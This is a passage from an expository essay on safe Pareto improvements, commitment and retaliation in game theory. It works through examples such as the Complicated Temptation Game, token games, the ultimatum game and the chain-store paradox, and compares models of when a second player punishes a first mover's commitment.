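| R2 | 1, 2 | 2, 5 |

Player 1's robot has the same utilities as in the default game between T1, T2, C1 and C2, and each of player 2's payoffs is one unit higher. The two games are therefore isomorphic, with R1 in place of T1, F1 in place of C1, and likewise for Project 2. By the second assumption, if the robots would have reached (T1, C1), they now reach (R1, F1), and the other three outcomes correspond in the same way.

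The next table gives the players' true payoffs in each case. The last column shows what they get if player 1 simply commits to R1, the commitment Oesterheld and Conitzer mention in their objection.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | After the unilateral SPI | After a plain commitment to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| T1, C2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| T2, C1 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 |
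| T2, C2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Under the SPI, player 2 gains one unit in every row, and player 1 gains one or two.

### Why the robot needs new utilities

If player 1 only forbade stealing and left her robot's utilities alone, the robots would still have to choose a project, but Project 1 would become relatively less attractive to her robot. By default, her robot prefers Project 1 if it assigns a probability above 1/4 to player 2's robot choosing Project 1. Without stealing, this threshold would rise to 1/3, because working on Project 2 alone would give her 3 instead of 1. Project 2 would then be the safer choice for her robot, and player 2's robot might anticipate this.

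The players could then reach (R2, F2) instead of (T1, C1), which would lower player 1's payoff from 4 to 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the opposite case, in which player 2 might fear a shift towards Project 1. If (R1, F1) replaced (T2, C2), his payoff would fall from 4 to 3. The new utilities bring the threshold back to 1/4, so neither player has a reason to expect a shift.

### What a plain commitment does to the second player

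If player 1 commits to R1, player 2 best-responds with F1 and gets 3. He would have had less under three of the four defaults, and more only if the robots had worked together on Project 2. If they would have failed to coordinate, both players prefer the plain commitment over the SPI. In the default game's mixed equilibrium, for example, they would average 1.75 each. The SPI raises this to about 2.8 each, while the plain commitment gives 5 to player 1 and 3 to player 2.

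If player 2 was confident of getting Project 2, he will still see R1 as lowering his payoff by one unit. He can punish player 1 by sending his robot to Project 2 anyway, which lowers his own payoff from 3 to 2 and hers from 5 to 2. If player 1 knew that (T2, C2) was the default, she would be sure of getting 3 from the SPI. She would do better with R1 unless she expected him to retaliate more than two-thirds of the time.

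Player 1 can also protect player 2 without changing any utilities. If she commits to R2, he responds with F2, and the payoffs are (3, 5). No default would have given him more than 4. This is not an SPI, because player 1 might end up worse off than under the default, which would have given her 4 if it was (T1, C1). But if she follows the safe Pareto condition only because she fears retaliation, she has no obvious need to satisfy the half of it that protects her.

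R1 is Player 1's best plain commitment, but if she can randomise, her Stackelberg commitment is to play T1 with probability 9/19, T2 with 3/19 and R1 with 7/19. Player 2 is then indifferent between C1, C2 and F1. If he chooses F1, she averages 5.63 and he averages 1.11, which is well below what he would get by default from working together on either project.

### Checking the commitment after play

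The unilateral SPI works only if player 2 believes player 1's robot has new utilities. After the game, he can check that it didn't steal, but he can't tell from one choice between R1 and R2 what it was maximising. Player 1 may also be tempted to cheat. If she expects player 2 to choose Project 1 with probability between 1/4 and 1/3, she would prefer a robot with her true payoffs, which would choose Project 2.

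In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that are verifiable ex post, meaning that others can detect a violation by observing the game. They argue that an outside enforcer, such as a court, can hardly work without this verifiability. Stackelberg commitments are verifiable in this sense, and public randomness or cryptographic coin flips can show that a player has carried out a lottery honestly. But verifying a representative's utilities would require seeing how it makes decisions. They think this is possible in some cases, but probably not when people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their heads.

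They therefore look for SPIs that don't depend on changed utilities. The simplest method is disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions, as Player 1 does by committing to R in the simple Temptation Game. In the complicated version, disarmament alone is not enough to prove that restricting the robot to R1 and R2 is an SPI, because the new game is not isomorphic to the old one under Player 1's true payoffs.

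Another method is a token game, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate with two countries' dispute over a seaway. Each country can send its navy or make an announcement. If both make announcements, they get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, they lose 10 each. In the token game, the countries write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper instead of acting, and reveal them at the same time. For each combination, they have committed in advance to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes.

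The lotteries turn every default payoff v into an average payoff of 0.6v + 2. The token game is therefore isomorphic to the original, and the countries can play it without representatives. Default payoffs of 5 for one country and 0 for the other become averages of 5 and 2. If both countries would have lost 10, the formula gives each an average loss of 4, although the paper's table lists 5.5.

The guarantee holds whichever default the players would have reached, but it applies to their average payoffs, not the result of the random draw. To produce the averages of 5 and 2, the countries accept a two-thirds chance of (8, −1) and a one-third chance of (−1, 8). The country that would have had 0 will therefore probably end up with −1. It gains on average, but it may still feel cheated if it judges the agreement by the final result.

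Token games require both players to commit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider a method that one player can use alone, if she can credibly reveal what she would have done by default. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 1 might promise to play R1 if her robot would have chosen T1, and R2 if it would have chosen T2. Player 2 could check afterwards that she kept the promise, and player 1 would not have to change the robot's utilities. However, they show that finding such a unilateral SPI is NP-hard in general.

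### How often one player can meet the condition

A first mover can adjust her own representative's utilities but not player 2's, so the new game can be isomorphic to the default only if player 2's existing payoffs allow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that in their example player 2's payoffs in the two games "happen to be the same up to a constant". If player 2 got 6 instead of 5 at (R2, F2), the new game would be even better for him, but it would no longer be isomorphic to the default, and the proof would fail.

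Such a match is plausible when the first mover can remove a conflict that lowers player 2's payoff by the same amount whatever else happens. But if the payoffs are drawn independently at random from a continuous range, an exact match has probability zero. Without such a match, a first mover who can find a unilateral SPI under the two assumptions can also find one that only commits to a single action.

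In about 2 per cent of random two-by-two games, Player 1 can meet the safe Pareto condition by giving up a dominant action. She has a dominant action in half of all games. Giving it up changes Player 2's best response with probability 1/2. The new outcome is then better than the default for her with probability 1/6, and for him with probability 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/48.

In another 1/48 of games, the new outcome is better for her but worse for him. Player 1 can therefore meet the safe Pareto condition and keep her whole gain in half of the two-by-two games where dominance determines the default and she can gain by committing to a single action. In the other half, she has to give up the whole gain to meet the condition.

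In larger games, an SPI may be hard to find even if one exists. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete, even with two players and even for unilateral SPIs. This means the problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check.

The proof is easiest to see for joint SPIs. Removing dominated actions is quick. One must then pair each remaining action with an action of the original game, so that each outcome is replaced by one at least as good for everyone. This resembles searching a large network for a smaller pattern of connections, a problem known to be NP-complete. Oesterheld and Conitzer write the network and the pattern as payoff tables to show that a fast method for finding SPIs would also solve the network problem.

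The difficulty of the search depends mainly on the size of the reduced game, the game left after removing dominated actions. If the players have m actions in total and l of them remain, the search takes on the order of mˡ steps. For the Complicated Temptation Game, that is 8⁴ = 4,096, which is trivial for a computer. A Stackelberg leader facing one follower has an easier problem, since she solves only one linear program for each of his actions.

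In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how common SPIs are. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three-by-three to nine-by-nine, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They checked whether each game had a strict SPI under several kinds of commitment, all of them joint, so the results don't show how often one player could achieve an SPI alone.

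The middle column of the table uses ordinary dominance. The last column also removes actions that are worse than some lottery over other actions.

| Joint commitment | Games with an SPI | With the stronger notion of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Restricted actions and new utilities | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| The same, with copies of actions | 7.4% | 9.5% |
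| Restricted actions, new utilities and payments | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Token game, with players able to burn money | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 51.6% |

The unilateral SPI in the Complicated Temptation Game uses restricted actions and new utilities. When both players can give such instructions, an SPI exists in 6.4 per cent of the games. This rises to 7.4 per cent if they can also copy an action and assign each copy a different utility. Any unilateral SPI in these games would also be a joint SPI that allows such copies, so at most 7.4 per cent of the games have a unilateral SPI.

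Payments make a large difference in token games, partly because they allow safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that benefit only one player. These make up 71 per cent of the SPIs that Sauerberg and Oesterheld found for token games with payments. They still meet the safe Pareto condition because the other player does no worse than before.

The frequencies also depend on how realistic the random games are. Most of these methods need dominated actions, which are rare in large games with independent payoffs. Real conflicts often have a wasteful part that the players could remove, such as the armies in the desert example, so SPIs may be more common there. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with normally distributed payoffs, but those payoffs were also independent.

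If the players can involve an outsider, SPIs exist in almost every game where the total payoff varies between outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken, in which a clash costs each player 9 and every other outcome gives them 6 in total. The players agree never to really clash. Instead, they play a token game, and if it ends in a clash, they choose an outcome worth 6 in total and give the 24 they have saved to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance. A buyer who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 would pay up to 2/3 for this right. The players share the price and otherwise end up exactly where they would have by default. This again requires both players to commit.

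### When the same structure is not enough

Under the second assumption, only a game's payoffs matter. Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced the idea of focal points, argued that people often coordinate by relying on labels and context, so they may play two isomorphic games differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the game's description. The assumption would then either not apply or require the players to carry the context over along with the actions. They don't formalize this and instead assume that context doesn't affect the decision.

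On this reply, the theorem still holds but applies to fewer cases. In the Complicated Temptation Game, the projects keep their names, so if Project 1 was the obvious choice before, it probably still is. The desert example is less clear, because a human negotiator might demand territory more readily when no armies are present, even if his contract penalises a clash of unarmed demands as heavily as a war.

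With a unilateral SPI, the first mover's commitment is part of the context in which player 2 chooses. He has received no new instructions, and he has seen player 1 change the game. He may conclude that she is eager to avoid conflict, and so hold out for Project 2 even though he would have accepted Project 1 by default. If her robot still chooses Project 1, she gets 2 instead of the 4 she would have had at (T1, C1). Player 2 also gets 2, the same as under the default, so he loses nothing by holding out.

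## Models in which the second player retaliates

Economists had studied prior commitment, retributive emotions and reputation as causes of retaliation for decades before Oesterheld and Conitzer sketched them. Their models show how retaliation can be worth what the second player gives up to carry it out, and how badly the first mover must treat him before he retaliates. This threshold matters because the safe Pareto condition protects the first mover only if the second player tolerates any payoff at or above his default.

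### A policy fixed in advance

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. She makes a binding public bet with a third party that she will forfeit $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost her over $21,000, so the seller can only take her offer or leave it. This is a Stackelberg commitment, and Schelling already notes the exception that concerns Oesterheld and Conitzer, which is that the tactic fails if the seller is so angry that he keeps the house "in sheer spite".

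The seller can also prepare for such tactics. If he has already bound himself to refuse anything below $19,000, and the buyer knows it, her best option is to pay $19,000. Which of them commits first is a separate problem. Schelling points out that someone who makes such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind himself to it, because if the threat works, he never has to act on it. He might sign a contract with a third party, stake his reputation, or hand the matter over to an agent who loses nothing by retaliating.

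A fixed policy changes the first mover's best choice. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, she commits to playing U with probability p. If player 2 responds with R, she gets 2 + p and he gets 1 − p. Suppose he has bound himself to respond with L whenever her commitment would leave him less than some threshold t between 0.5 and 1. Her best choice is then p = 1 − t, which gives him t and her 3 − t. With a threshold of 0.75 she gets 2.25, and with a threshold of 1 she always plays D and gets 2.

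If Player 2 can choose his threshold freely, he will choose 1, his default payoff, since no commitment Player 1 would make gives him more. But in other games his best threshold is above the default. Suppose that in the Complicated Temptation Game both players know the default is (T1, C1), with payoffs of 4 and 2. The unilateral SPI would lead to (R1, F1) and raise these to 5 and 3. Player 2 can do better by binding himself to punish any commitment that leaves him less than 3.9 on average. If she commits to R1, he sends his robot to Project 2 and both get 2. She could refuse to commit and take her default of 4, but she does slightly better with a public lottery that selects R1 with probability 0.55 and R2 with probability 0.45. This gives her 4.1 on average and him 3.9.

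A second player who can commit therefore has reason to claim nearly all the gains over the default, and to punish a first mover who meets the safe Pareto condition but keeps a share of the gains for herself. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a more modest policy, which punishes only commitments that clearly leave him worse off. Schelling gives one reason why the second player might settle for that policy, which is that a commitment usually has to rest on a principle if others are to believe it. A union would struggle to hold out for $2.07½ an hour, because nobody would see why it couldn't accept five cents less, unless it justified the same figure as a cost-of-living increase. Refusing to be made worse off is a principle in a way that demanding a payoff of 3.9 is not. But splitting the gains equally is also a principle, so the second player might credibly hold out for more than the safe Pareto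 condition guarantees him.

### Anger as a commitment

Schelling also considers a person who pretends to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage to himself. He adds that this option is "most readily available to the truly revengeful". The economist Robert Frank built a theory on this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In his example, Smith covets a briefcase worth $200 that belongs to Jones. If Smith steals it, Jones can take him to court and get it back, but will lose $300 in earnings for the day. If Jones cares only about money, he will let the matter drop, and Smith, knowing this, will steal the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones flies into a rage over theft, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to go to court.

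Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *How the Mind Works* (1997), in the passage that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite. He compares vengeful passion to a doomsday machine that retaliates automatically and so can't be talked out of it. Such a machine deters nobody if its owner keeps it secret. Frank therefore emphasizes the visible signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, which are hard to fake. A first mover who deals with strangers through contracts or software may see none of these signs, and may provoke someone she would have treated more carefully face to face.

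Frank's theory explains why it can help to have a temper, but what triggers the anger varies. Jones is angry because he has lost something he already had, so his trigger is being made worse off than the default. In trade, Frank calls a transaction fair if it divides the surplus about equally. A buyer offered a monopolist's product at slightly less than it is worth to him would gain from the deal, but may still be angry enough to walk away.

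### Rejecting only some of the time

If the second player always refuses offers below a threshold, a slight disagreement about where it should be can prevent a deal. In the ultimatum game, if he insists on $5 out of $10 and the first player offers $4.99 because she thinks that is fair, both get nothing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, proposes that the second player should instead accept a low offer with a probability just low enough to make it unprofitable for the first player.

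Suppose the first player proposes a split of $10 and the second player considers $5 fair. If she offers him q, less than $5, he accepts with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01, and she keeps 10 − q if he does. With an exponent of exactly 1, her expected payoff would be $5 for any such offer. The extra 0.01 makes her expected payoff fall slightly as her offer gets lower.

| Offer to him | He accepts with probability | Her average payoff | His average payoff |
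|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

She does best by offering $5, but if she makes an honest mistake about what he considers fair, most of the value remains. The same reasoning applies beyond the ultimatum game. If an unfair commitment gains her x over the one he considers fair, and retaliation would lower her payoff by h, he has to retaliate with a probability just above x/h to deter her. In Conitzer's game, playing U with probability 0.49 gains her 0.49 over plain D, and retaliation lowers her payoff by 2, so he needs to retaliate a little over 24.5 per cent of the time. This lowers his payoff by only about 0.005 on average.

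The calculation assumes that every second player the first mover might face follows the same policy. Yudkowsky gives an example in which most second players accept an offer of $3 with probability 0.7, so she averages $4.90 from it. But if more than one in 14 are "doves" who accept it with probability 0.9, her average rises above $5 and she does better by making the low offer. The others then have to refuse more often to make up for the doves.

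She also has to be able to predict his policy, and he has to follow it after she makes the offer. Under standard decision theory he would then accept any positive amount, since refusing can no longer influence her offer. Yudkowsky relies on logical decision theory, in which a player chooses as if setting the policy that others predict when they reason about him. That may suit programs that can read each other's code, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has formally derived his solution. A person can get the same effect by committing to the policy beforehand.

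Yudkowsky assumes the fair amount as well. In the ultimatum game he takes it from the Shapley value, a formula that pays each player according to what they add to the total, but he first presented the idea without defining fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he considers four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The players get 8 each if they never cooperate and 12 each if they always do. The first player proposes to defect in one round while the second always cooperates, which would give her 14 and him 9. The second player would get 1 more than he gets without an agreement, but Yudkowsky thinks the second player should obviously refuse, since otherwise nobody will offer him 12. He may accept a deal that gives him 10 and her 11, because she also gets less than the 12 she would get under the fair deal.

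If the default is mutual defection, the proposal of 14 and 9 meets the safe Pareto condition, but Yudkowsky's player still rejects it. A later formalisation, *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited. Players bring their fair sets to the game, and a fair set need not include every outcome that beats the default.

### Retaliating for the sake of reputation

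A player who can't commit may retaliate now so that others treat him better later. The economist Reinhard Selten found that this is surprisingly hard to justify in theory. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) presents his example, in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns. One town at a time, a local competitor moves first by deciding whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor stays out, the chain store earns 5 and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, the chain store moves second. It can tolerate the new shop, in which case both earn 2, or start a price war, in which case both earn 0.

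In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter and the store never fights. In the last town, the store has no later competitor to deter, so it will tolerate entry, and the competitor will enter. In the town before that, a fight can't influence the last competitor, who will enter in any case, so the store has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. By tolerating everyone, the store earns 40 in total, less than the 45 it would earn from nine towns alone if fighting the first seven competitors scared off the next nine.

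Selten found the deterrent strategy more convincing than this conclusion, and called the conflict the chain-store paradox. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolve it by making the competitors slightly unsure about the store. With a small probability the store is "strong", meaning it prefers a price war to tolerating a competitor. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the usual payoffs. Let b be the probability of a price war that makes a competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. With Selten's payoffs, b is 1/2.

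Suppose the competitors begin with a 10 per cent suspicion that the store is strong. In the last town only a strong store fights, so the risk of a fight is 10 per cent and the competitor enters. In the second-last town, a weak store can gain by fighting, because it will then look strong. But if it fought every time, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that a fight raises the last competitor's suspicion to the level where entering and staying out are equally attractive.

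For the second-last competitor, this makes the total risk of a fight 20 per cent. If nobody has entered before, the risk is 40 per cent for the third-last competitor and 80 per cent for the fourth-last, and all earlier competitors would certainly face a fight. The first 17 therefore stay out. In general, the competitor with n towns left, including its own, stays out if the suspicion exceeds b to the power of n. Because b to the power of n shrinks quickly as n grows, even a 1 per cent suspicion keeps out the first 14.

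Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a similar result in 1982 by assuming a different kind of doubt. In Trockel's simplified version of their model, the competitors suspect that the store may be able only to fight. In both models, a weak store acts tough because others believe that tough stores might exist, and it seldom has to fight because few competitors test it. Deterrence can break down if the first mover also has a reputation to protect. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, a single competitor can enter repeatedly, and the store is also unsure about the competitor's payoffs. Both sides may then keep up a costly price war, each hoping the other will give in.

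Trockel wanted a solution that did not depend on doubts about the store's payoffs. He has the store decide how it would react in each town before the competitor moves, without telling the competitor. A competitor who has watched seven price wars can then expect an eighth and still believe the store is rational. Trockel argues that the change makes no real difference to the store, since its plan matters only if someone enters. But the threat in Selten's game lacked credibility because the store could reconsider after entry, which Trockel's version rules out.

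Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, suggested that each player should assign probabilities to every later choice and work backwards from them. This is probably the most practical advice for a first mover deciding whether to commit, because she only needs to know how likely the second player is to retaliate after each commitment, not why he might.

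Selten's argument starts from the last round, so it does not apply when there is no known last round. Suppose that retaliating lowers the second player's payoff by c now and raises it by g in every later round. He values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is below 1 and also reflects the chance that there will be no next round. The later gains are then worth δg + δ²g + δ³g + … = δg/(1 − δ). Retaliation is worthwhile for him if c is at most this amount, or equivalently if δ is at least c/(c + g).

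| What he punishes | What he gets in later rounds | Cost c | Gain g | Lowest δ at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with 0.49 on U, Conitzer's game | 1 instead of 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Offer of $1 out of $10 | $5 instead of $1 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| R1, Complicated Temptation Game | 3.9 instead of 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | $5 instead of $4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Plain D, Conitzer's game | 1, as before | 1 | 0 | Never |

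The table is based on the assumption that one act of retaliation changes all later offers, which would otherwise have stayed the same. It also shows that a patient player may punish R1 to build a reputation, even when R1 leaves him better off than the default would have, if he thinks he can get more next time. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed more generally in 1989 that a very patient player who meets a series of one-time opponents can get almost as much as if he could commit publicly to his favourite strategy. This holds as long as the opponents give some probability to his being the kind of person who always plays that way, and can learn from what they see.

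Oesterheld and Conitzer call a reputation for accepting safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) beneficial. It serves the second player better than a reputation for rejecting all commitments, but a reputation for accepting only generous commitments would serve him better still. However, first movers must find his reputation plausible. If they have met people who resent losses but never anyone who demands 90 per cent of the gains, he can more easily pass himself off as someone who resents losses.

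### Retaliating because he wants to

The models so far assume that a self-interested player accepts a loss from retaliating in order to gain some later advantage. But people may also refuse a bad deal simply because they dislike it. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* suggests that responders in the ultimatum game may turn down money because of inequality aversion, reciprocity or social norms.

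Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known model of inequality aversion in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). A player who receives x while the other receives a larger amount y has utility x − α(y − x), where α measures how much he minds being behind. (Another parameter measures how much he minds being ahead, but it plays no role when he gets the smaller share.) In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share s below one half has utility s − α(1 − 2s). If he refuses, both players get nothing and his utility is 0. He therefore accepts only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α).

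A responder with no envy (α = 0) accepts any offer. With α at 0.5 he wants at least a quarter of the total, with α at 1 a third, and with α at 4 four-ninths. However envious he is, he never turns down an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt suggested, as a rough fit to the experiments, that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. A selfish first mover who faces this population can offer four-ninths, which everyone accepts, and keep 0.56 of the total. She does slightly better by offering a third, which earns her 0.6 on average even though one responder in ten retaliates by refusing.

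This model doesn't include the default. If the payoffs in Conitzer's game are sums of money, a player 2 who responds to plain D with R gets 1 while she gets 2, so his utility is 1 − α. If he responds with L, both get nothing. He therefore punishes plain D if his α is above 1, even though R would give him the same 1 he would have got by default. He punishes the lottery with probability 0.49 on U if his α is just over 0.01 or higher.

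Fehr and Schmidt's player looks only at the result, and would resent an unequal result just as much if the first mover had no choice. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), Matthew Rabin lets players care about intentions. A player is willing to give something up to help those who are kind to him and to hurt those who are unkind. Rabin measures a player's kindness against the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs she could have given the other player, ignoring options that are needlessly bad for both. In 2004, Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended this approach to games where players move in turn, so that the second player can reassess the first mover's intentions after seeing her move.

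Suppose the first mover has $10 but the rules only let her offer the second player $0, $1 or $2. If she expects him to accept, the midpoint of what she can give him is $1, so an offer of $2 is kind and he has no reason to refuse it. Fehr and Schmidt's player still refuses $2 if his α is above 1/3. Yudkowsky's player would accept it, because $2 is the most she can offer and refusing can't induce a better offer. Yudkowsky remarks that, for the same reason, nobody should turn down the harvest of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

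In Conitzer's game, the lotteries that don't needlessly hurt both players give a best-responding player 2 a payoff between 0.5 and 1, so the neutral standard is the midpoint, 0.75. Player 1 could play U with probability 0.25, which gives her 2.25 and him 0.75. He would then have no unkindness to punish, even though he would lose a quarter of his default payoff. Below 0.75 he starts to resent the commitment, but he retaliates only if his resentment outweighs the payoff he would give up by retaliating.

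### How a taste for retaliation could spread

If retaliation is costly, one might expect people who enjoy it to end up poorer than others, and such preferences to die out. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari addressed this in 1992 with what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In their approach, people act on their preferences, including any wish to punish, but the preferences that spread are those of the people who earn the highest material payoffs, not counting any satisfaction from revenge.

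How well retaliators do depends on whether first movers can recognise them. Suppose first movers can offer $5 or $2 out of $10, and retaliators refuse $2 while everyone else accepts it. If a first mover can tell which type she faces, she offers retaliators $5 and the others $2. Retaliators earn more and become more common, even though they never have to refuse an offer. If she can't tell, she offers everyone $2 as long as fewer than three in eight people are retaliators. Retaliators then earn nothing and become rarer. Above three in eight, she offers everyone $5, and neither type has an advantage.

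This supports Frank's emphasis on visible emotion, but it also makes the spread of retaliation less certain. In this example, a few retaliators whom first movers can't recognise would not survive. A large group of them can protect everyone else, but the others then have no reason to become retaliators. As with reputation, selection doesn't favour the default in particular, since a visible type who held out for $6 would earn even more if first movers could still make that offer.

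### Where the threshold lies

The table compares what the different second players will tolerate in Conitzer's game. Payoffs are treated as money, and player 1 can commit to any lottery.

| Player 2 | Lowest payoff he tolerates | Player 1's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always best-responds | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Judges intentions | 0.75 or less | 2.25 or more |
| Dislikes inequality, α = 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.17 |
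| Dislikes inequality, α = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuses to fall below his default | 1 | 2 |
| Dislikes inequality, α above 1 | Punishes every profitable commitment | 1 |

Plain D, which meets the safe Pareto condition, is player 1's best choice against the players with a threshold of 1. She gives away more than she needs to against those with lower thresholds, and the most envious player punishes her even though she has met the condition.

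In other games the gap can be much larger. If the default in the ultimatum game is that nobody gets anything, an offer of one cent meets the safe Pareto condition, but almost every model of retaliation predicts that some people will refuse it. The opposite can happen when the default favours the second player. Suppose the second player would have had 8 and the first 2, and the first player's commitment changes this to 6 each. A player in Fehr and Schmidt's model would not object to an equal result, but one who compares it with the default would see that he had lost a quarter of his payoff.

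Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler argued in 1986 that people judge a firm's prices and wages against a reference transaction, often the terms they are used to. People think it unfair if a firm increases its profit by making those terms worse, but don't generally object if it keeps a new gain for itself. Of these accounts, this one gives the safe Pareto condition the most direct support, because it predicts anger over losses and tolerance of unshared gains. A social norm that protects existing terms may also support the condition, but a norm of equal division would not.

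The default is also a more practical threshold than a fair share, because player 2 needs only his own payoffs to tell whether he is worse off than before. To judge whether his share is fair, he must compare his gains with player 1's. Yudkowsky concedes in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that one can rescale either player's utilities without changing the game, so there is no natural way to split them evenly. People do compare gains when money is at stake, but two countries that dispute a desert may not agree on what an equal division would be.

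However, people have experienced a reference transaction, whereas the default in an SPI never happened, so Player 2 can only compare his payoff with what he believes he would have received. If the unilateral SPI turns (T1, C1) into (R1, F1) in the Complicated Temptation Game, he gains one unit, but if he was confident that both robots would work on Project 2, he will believe he has lost one.

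## Weighing the two approaches

A leader rarely knows which kind of follower she faces, so she has to compare what the Stackelberg commitment gains her with the risk that it provokes him. Let S be her payoff from the Stackelberg commitment if he best-responds, and R her payoff if he retaliates. Let P be her payoff from the best option that meets the safe Pareto condition, and suppose for now that he never punishes that option. If he retaliates against the Stackelberg commitment with probability q, she averages (1 − q)S + qR. This exceeds P as long as q is below

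(S − P)/(S − R).

The numerator is what she gives up by following the condition, and the denominator is what she loses if he retaliates. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the even lottery gives S = 3.5 and R = 1.5, and plain D gives P = 3, so the limit is 1/4. The limit varies a great deal between games:

| Game and commitment | S | P | R | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer and Sandholm's game, even lottery | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 25% |
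| Bagwell's game, even lottery | 5.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 75% |
| Desert, Aliceland demands, both would have refrained | 2 | 1 | −3 | 20% |
| Complicated Temptation Game, plain R1, default (T2, C2) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The leader can tolerate the highest risk of retaliation in Bagwell's game, but her commitment also hurts the follower most there. Any commitment that gets him to play R leaves him with less than his default payoff of 4, so she can meet the condition only by giving up her whole gain. If she commits anyway, the high limit may not protect her, because a follower who has lost 1.5 units has more reason to retaliate than one who has lost half a unit, and the risk may therefore be higher too.

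The limit also depends on how player 2 retaliates. The figure for R1 assumes that he sends his robot to the other project. If he instead denies access altogether, he loses 3, player 1 gets nothing, and the limit drops from 67 to 40 per cent.

### How the risk grows with the follower's loss

If the leader plays U with probability p, retaliating lowers the follower's payoff by 1 − 2p, so he can punish the even lottery (p = 1/2) without loss, but not plain D (p = 0). His shortfall from the default is p. As the leader concedes more by lowering p, the follower therefore has less to resent and loses more by retaliating.

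She can therefore choose from a range of commitments. Suppose that 30 per cent of followers would punish the even lottery and none would punish plain D. The even lottery then gives her 2.9 on average, less than the 3 she gets from plain D. But a lottery in between may beat both, depending on how quickly the risk falls as she concedes more.

| Share of followers who retaliate | Her best p | Risk at that p | Her average payoff |
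|---|---|---|---|
| 30% at any shortfall, however small | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| In proportion to the shortfall (0.6p) | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| In proportion to its square (1.2p²) | 0.21 | 5% | 3.10 |
| 30% if twice the shortfall exceeds the cost of retaliating, otherwise none | 0.25 | 0 | 3.25 |

In the first two rows, the first mover should follow the safe Pareto condition exactly. In the others, she does better by taking a little from the follower, because few people would retaliate over so little. A small shortfall of p gains her p but brings an expected loss of 2 times the risk of retaliation, so plain D is best only if the risk rises steeply from the start, by at least half a percentage point for each hundredth of a unit she takes from him.

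A sharp rise in the risk of retaliation below the default is plausible if followers act on a principle such as refusing to be made worse off, but less so if they weigh their anger against what they would lose by retaliating. Even followers with sharp thresholds may disagree about what the default was, and the risk then rises gradually across the population. The retaliation argument therefore supports leaving the follower *near* his default more strongly than it supports the exact safe Pareto condition.

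A leader who knows little about followers might still prefer the exact condition as a rule of thumb. She loses half a unit by choosing plain D if the follower would have best-responded to the even lottery, but 1.5 units by choosing the even lottery if he retaliates.

### Followers who are hostile anyway

Some followers will harm the leader whatever she does, and the break-even rule must exclude them. If a share c of followers is hostile regardless, plain D gives her 3 − 2c on average. If another share b retaliates only when she pushes them below the default, the even lottery gives her 3.5 − 2(b + c). The lottery is therefore better if b is below 1/4, whatever the value of c. She needs to know how much more hostility the lottery would provoke than plain D. Evidence that followers are often hostile supports the safe Pareto condition only if they are less hostile to leaders who follow it.

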